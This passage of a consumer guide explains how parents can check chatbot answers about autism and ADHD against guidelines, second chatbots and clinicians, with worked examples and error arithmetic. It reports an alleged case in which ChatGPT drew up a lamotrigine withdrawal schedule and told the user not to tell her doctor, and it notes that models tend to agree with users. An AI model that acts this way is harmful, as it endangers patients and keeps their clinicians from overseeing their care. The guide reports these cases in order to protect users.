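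The "About" page normally shows who runs a site and how they produce their information. The National Autistic Society's *Our advice and guidance content process* explains that a committee that includes autistic people chooses the topics, and that analysts then gather evidence from research papers and other sources. Autistica, a British autism research charity, describes its process in *About our information*. By contrast, the disclaimer under Meyer's article on ADHD says that content on the site may come from AI tools, so someone who checks a chatbot's answer against a page like that may be comparing it with another chatbot's output.

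This step catches invented references, misquoted pages and sources that are selling something. It misses errors on respectable pages, and it only covers the sources the chatbot chose. An answer can also leave out the most important point even when a page supports every sentence in it.

A clinical guideline is better for finding omissions, the most common fault in the audits of autism and ADHD answers. To produce one, a panel reviews the research and recommends what clinicians should do. NICE publishes its guidelines free online, and a search for "NICE ADHD guideline" finds the right one. Parents don't need to read it all, because the recommendations are in short numbered paragraphs, and the medication section takes perhaps ten minutes to read. The psychiatrists who audited ChatGPT's ADHD answers graded them partly against NICE's advice.

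Calissa Leslie-Miller, who led an early study of how 116 parents judged ChatGPT's health text, recommends relying only on information that agrees with a source not produced by generative AI (Lynch, 2024, *ChatGPT needs expert supervision to help parents with children's health care information*). A clinical guideline is one such source, but panels revise guidelines slowly and write them for typical patients. Guidelines may also not cover a fringe treatment, because no panel has thought it worth a recommendation.

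### Asking a second chatbot

Wachter told the Associated Press that he sometimes puts the same information into ChatGPT and Gemini and feels "a little bit more secure" when they agree. None of the official guidance described above recommends this. This check works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and researchers have measured how much their mistakes differ.

Gorbett and colleagues give the chance that two models both accept a false claim as:

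p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors were unrelated (ρ = 0), both would accept only 0.5%, and a second opinion would be very valuable. If every error of the better model were also an error of the worse one, both would accept 5%, and the second opinion would add nothing to the better model's answer. With a correlation of 0.25, which the researchers measured for models' text answers, both would accept about 2.1%, about four times the rate for unrelated errors.

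Choosing a second model from another company made little difference in tests that read the models' internal activity. When the two models came from different families, both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% by one method and 8.4% by another when they came from the same family. The tests used only models with downloadable weights, not the leading commercial chatbots.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. This makes comparing answers from today's best chatbots a less reliable way to catch mistakes.

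Some medical tests look more encouraging. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 96% to 98% of 233 questions right and that their patterns of error differed, especially between Claude and Gemini. The differences seem smaller for someone who starts with GPT-5.1, because the paper's significance tests imply that Claude and Gemini each failed four of the five questions it got wrong. Five errors is a very small sample, but on these figures checking with a second chatbot would have exposed at most one or two of them.

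The models in *LiveMedBench* differed more. Its reported overlap means only about 39 of one model's 100 worst cases were also among another's 100 worst. Models also often disagree about prescriptions. In *Performance of large language models in prescription review*, five models were either all correct or all incorrect on 51% of 270 checks, but on only 12 of the 33 about interactions between medicines. Someone who asked all five about an interaction would usually get conflicting answers, with no way of telling which to believe.

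A second chatbot is therefore good for finding disagreements but poor at confirming answers. The user should paste in the original question without the first chatbot's reply, since models tend to agree with what users tell them. *The Patient Is Always Right?* treats "another AI told me" as a form of pressure, and one of its simulated patients uses that argument.

### Taking the answer to a professional

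Nearly all the published advice ends by recommending a check with a clinician, who can examine the patient, read the records and ask about things the user didn't think to mention. For medicines, a pharmacist can often check the answer without an appointment. No trial has tested this advice, but the reasons for it are obvious enough that the lack of one hardly matters here.

The American Psychological Association strongly recommends that people tell their health providers which AI tools they use, so that providers can spot guidance that is unsafe or conflicts with the treatment plan. Clinicians are getting used to these conversations. In the association's April 2026 survey of 1,242 US psychologists, 39% had talked with patients who had used AI to diagnose themselves, though only about one in sixteen of the psychologists invited completed the survey. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Counseling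 patients and families on using AI chatbots* advises making AI use a routine topic at appointments, like sleep or social media.

Patients who have consulted a chatbot should first describe the problem to the doctor in their own words, and only then mention what the chatbot suggested. Go Pan-woo, a South Korean neurologist, told The Korea Daily that some patients shape their account of their symptoms to fit the AI's suggestion, and that doctors then tend to think in that direction too, although tests often contradict it. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which doctors' diagnostic accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when they saw mistaken AI suggestions. Showing the doctor the chatbot exchange is better than summarising it, because the doctor can see what the patient's question left out.

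### Matching the effort to the stakes

People don't need to take every step for every question. How much checking an answer needs depends on what happens if it is wrong.

| What hangs on the answer | Sensible check |
| --- | --- |
| Understanding a term, such as "executive function" | One page from a health service or established charity |
| Trying something harmless at home, such as a picture timetable | Try it and see |
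| Deciding whether to seek an assessment | The guideline's description of the condition, then a family doctor |
| Paying for a treatment | The regulator, the best trial, and a clinician with nothing to sell |
| Starting, stopping, combining or changing the dose of a medicine | The prescriber or a pharmacist, every time |
| A possible emergency | None: call the emergency number |

Supplements belong with the medicines because they can interact with prescriptions. Stopping a medicine belongs there too, even though it can feel cautious. In October 2026, the family of a 31-year-old Seattle engineer with epilepsy sued OpenAI. According to The Korea Daily, they allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day schedule for cutting her daily dose of lamotrigine from 400 mg to zero, adjusted it when she had seizures, and told her not to inform her doctor. She died of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. A court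 has yet to decide whether ChatGPT's replies caused her death. Any advice to hide a change of medicine from a doctor is a reason to call the doctor that day.

In an emergency, consulting a chatbot can delay care even if its answer is correct. Perrone says people should skip the chatbot if they have chest pain, shortness of breath or a severe headache. In Baylor College of Medicine's *Dr. Google, meet Dr. GPT*, Conner Earl, a trainee paediatrician, gives a similar list for children: a fever in a baby under three months, a seizure, blue lips and being hard to wake. If someone talks about self-harm, people should contact a crisis line or an emergency service.

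### Can a child take breaks from ADHD medication?

Suppose a mother asks, "Can my son have breaks from his ADHD medication?" and the chatbot replies that many families skip weekends and school holidays and that this is generally safe. This is typical of the answers that audits mark as incomplete. Much depends on the child and the medicine, and she has given no details about either.

She opens a new chat and asks again: "My son is nine and has taken methylphenidate for two years. He has grown slowly. Is a break over the summer a good idea, and what should we ask his doctor first?" If, according to the new reply, a break depends on his growth and the prescriber's advice, she can tell that "generally safe" in the first reply left something out.

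NICE's guideline on ADHD recommends that a specialist review the medication at least once a year and discuss whether to continue it. If a child's height has fallen significantly behind what is expected for their age, clinicians should consider a planned break over the school holidays so that the child can catch up. They can also consider a trial period without the medicine, or on a lower dose, when the balance of benefits and harms favours it. Planned breaks are therefore an accepted part of treatment, but NICE presents them as a decision that the family and the specialist make together, for a reason.

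The leaflet in the box adds information missing from both the first question and the first answer. "ADHD medication" includes several medicines, and the effect of skipping doses depends on which one the child takes. Methylphenidate leaves the body within about a day. Guanfacine needs to be reduced gradually because blood pressure can jump if a child stops suddenly. Atomoxetine takes weeks to reach its full effect, so skipping weekends makes little sense.

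The mother calls the clinic, since a second chatbot would be of little use at this point. She says she got the idea from ChatGPT and asks whether her son's growth chart justifies a break, when it should start and end, and what signs should make her end it early. He may well have a summer break, with someone measuring him before and after.

### Do stem cells help autism?

A father asks a chatbot whether stem cells help autism. It replies that early studies are promising but more research is needed, and gives nine links. Every part of that answer could be defended, but it could still lead him to spend thousands of pounds on the treatment.

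He asks a more specific question: "What did the largest randomised trial of stem cells or cord blood for autism find, and has any regulator approved the treatment?" Then he opens the links. Two lead to clinics that sell infusions, so he sets those aside. Another describes children who improved after treatment, but the study had no comparison group. Young autistic children often gain skills as they grow, and hopeful parents notice these gains, so improvement alone is weak evidence that the treatment worked. The largest trial, which tested cord blood, found no gain in social skills.

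NICE's guideline on supporting autistic children lists several treatments that clinicians should not use, including chelation and hyperbaric oxygen, but it has no recommendation on stem cells. A clinic might present this omission as an open question, but the FDA's 2021 notice to patients about regenerative medicine lists autism among the conditions for which the agency had approved no regenerative medicine product. The notice also warns of serious harms from unapproved products, including infections and tumours.

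The father can now conclude that there is no good evidence that stem cells help autistic children, and that there are known risks. If he is still tempted, his son's paediatrician can tell him whether a properly supervised trial is recruiting. A "trial" that charges families for the treatment is especially suspect.

### The arithmetic of checking

How much good checking does depends on how often people do it and how well it works. Let p be the share of answers that are misleading, c the chance that the user checks an answer, and d the chance that a check finds the fault. Then:

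remaining error = p × (1 − c × d)

In the ADHD audit, the share of misleading answers (p) was 13.6%. If a user checks half of the answers (c = 0.5) and spots four in five of the misleading ones they check (d = 0.8), they catch 40% of the misleading answers. About 8.2% of all answers are then misleading and undetected. The values of c and d are illustrative, and the table shows results for other values.

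| Chance of checking (c) | Chance that a check finds the fault (d) | Misleading answers that remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.33 | 0.8 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 6.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.7% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 12.2% |

The first row uses the share of people who opened any link in the Dutch experiment. A decent check that people make most of the time (4.9%) works better than a perfect one they make half the time (6.8%), which favors short checks. The last row is closer to "Do I have ADHD?", where users find hardly any of the faults by reading another web page, however diligently they do it.

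The formula assumes that users are equally likely to check right and wrong answers. If wrong answers looked suspicious and people checked 70% of them, 6.0% of all answers would still be wrong after checking, with d at 0.8. If wrong answers looked unusually convincing and people checked only 30% of them, 10.3% would. Lay people have had great trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones, so it would be optimistic to count on them to suspect the wrong ones. The formula also treats all errors as equally serious, which they aren't, so someone who will check only half of their answers should give priority to those about medicines.

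### When checking is itself too much

Many people ask a chatbot because they lack the time, money or access to a doctor that they would need to check its answer. Among recent users of AI for health in the poll that Swenson and Sanders describe, about four in ten wanted help outside normal hours, three in ten did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and two in ten had no time to make an appointment. Telling people to ask their doctor is poor advice if they can't see one. Wachter defends chatbots on the grounds that "the alternative often is nothing".

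Many people with ADHD have trouble following a six-step procedure. *I use ChatGPT to humanize my words* (2026) reviews research reporting that some autistic people use chatbots for help with everyday chores. Telling them to verify everything gives them another chore when they were using the chatbot to save effort.

This is a good objection to long checklists but a weaker one to checking itself. Most questions need one check or none, and people can do some of the work in advance. Earl advises parents to find an after-hours nurse line before they need it and save the number. In Australia, healthdirect runs a free 24-hour line. Bookmarking one good website saves a search later. A chatbot can also draft a message to the surgery or cut a list of worries down to three questions, and neither task requires it to be right about medicine.

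Other people can also help check an answer. ASERT's *Supporting Individuals in Using AI Chatbots* encourages caregivers to go through privacy settings and important facts with the autistic person they support. This suits some adults but would irritate others, who may prefer to ask a friend.

These checks don't help much with finding out whether someone has autism or ADHD, because a nurse can't assess anyone for either over the telephone. Adults who read "this sounds like ADHD" in a chatbot's answer can treat it as a reason to join the waiting list for an assessment, and leave medicines alone until they have been assessed. They can try timers, written reminders and a quieter desk straight away, since none of these requires a diagnosis.
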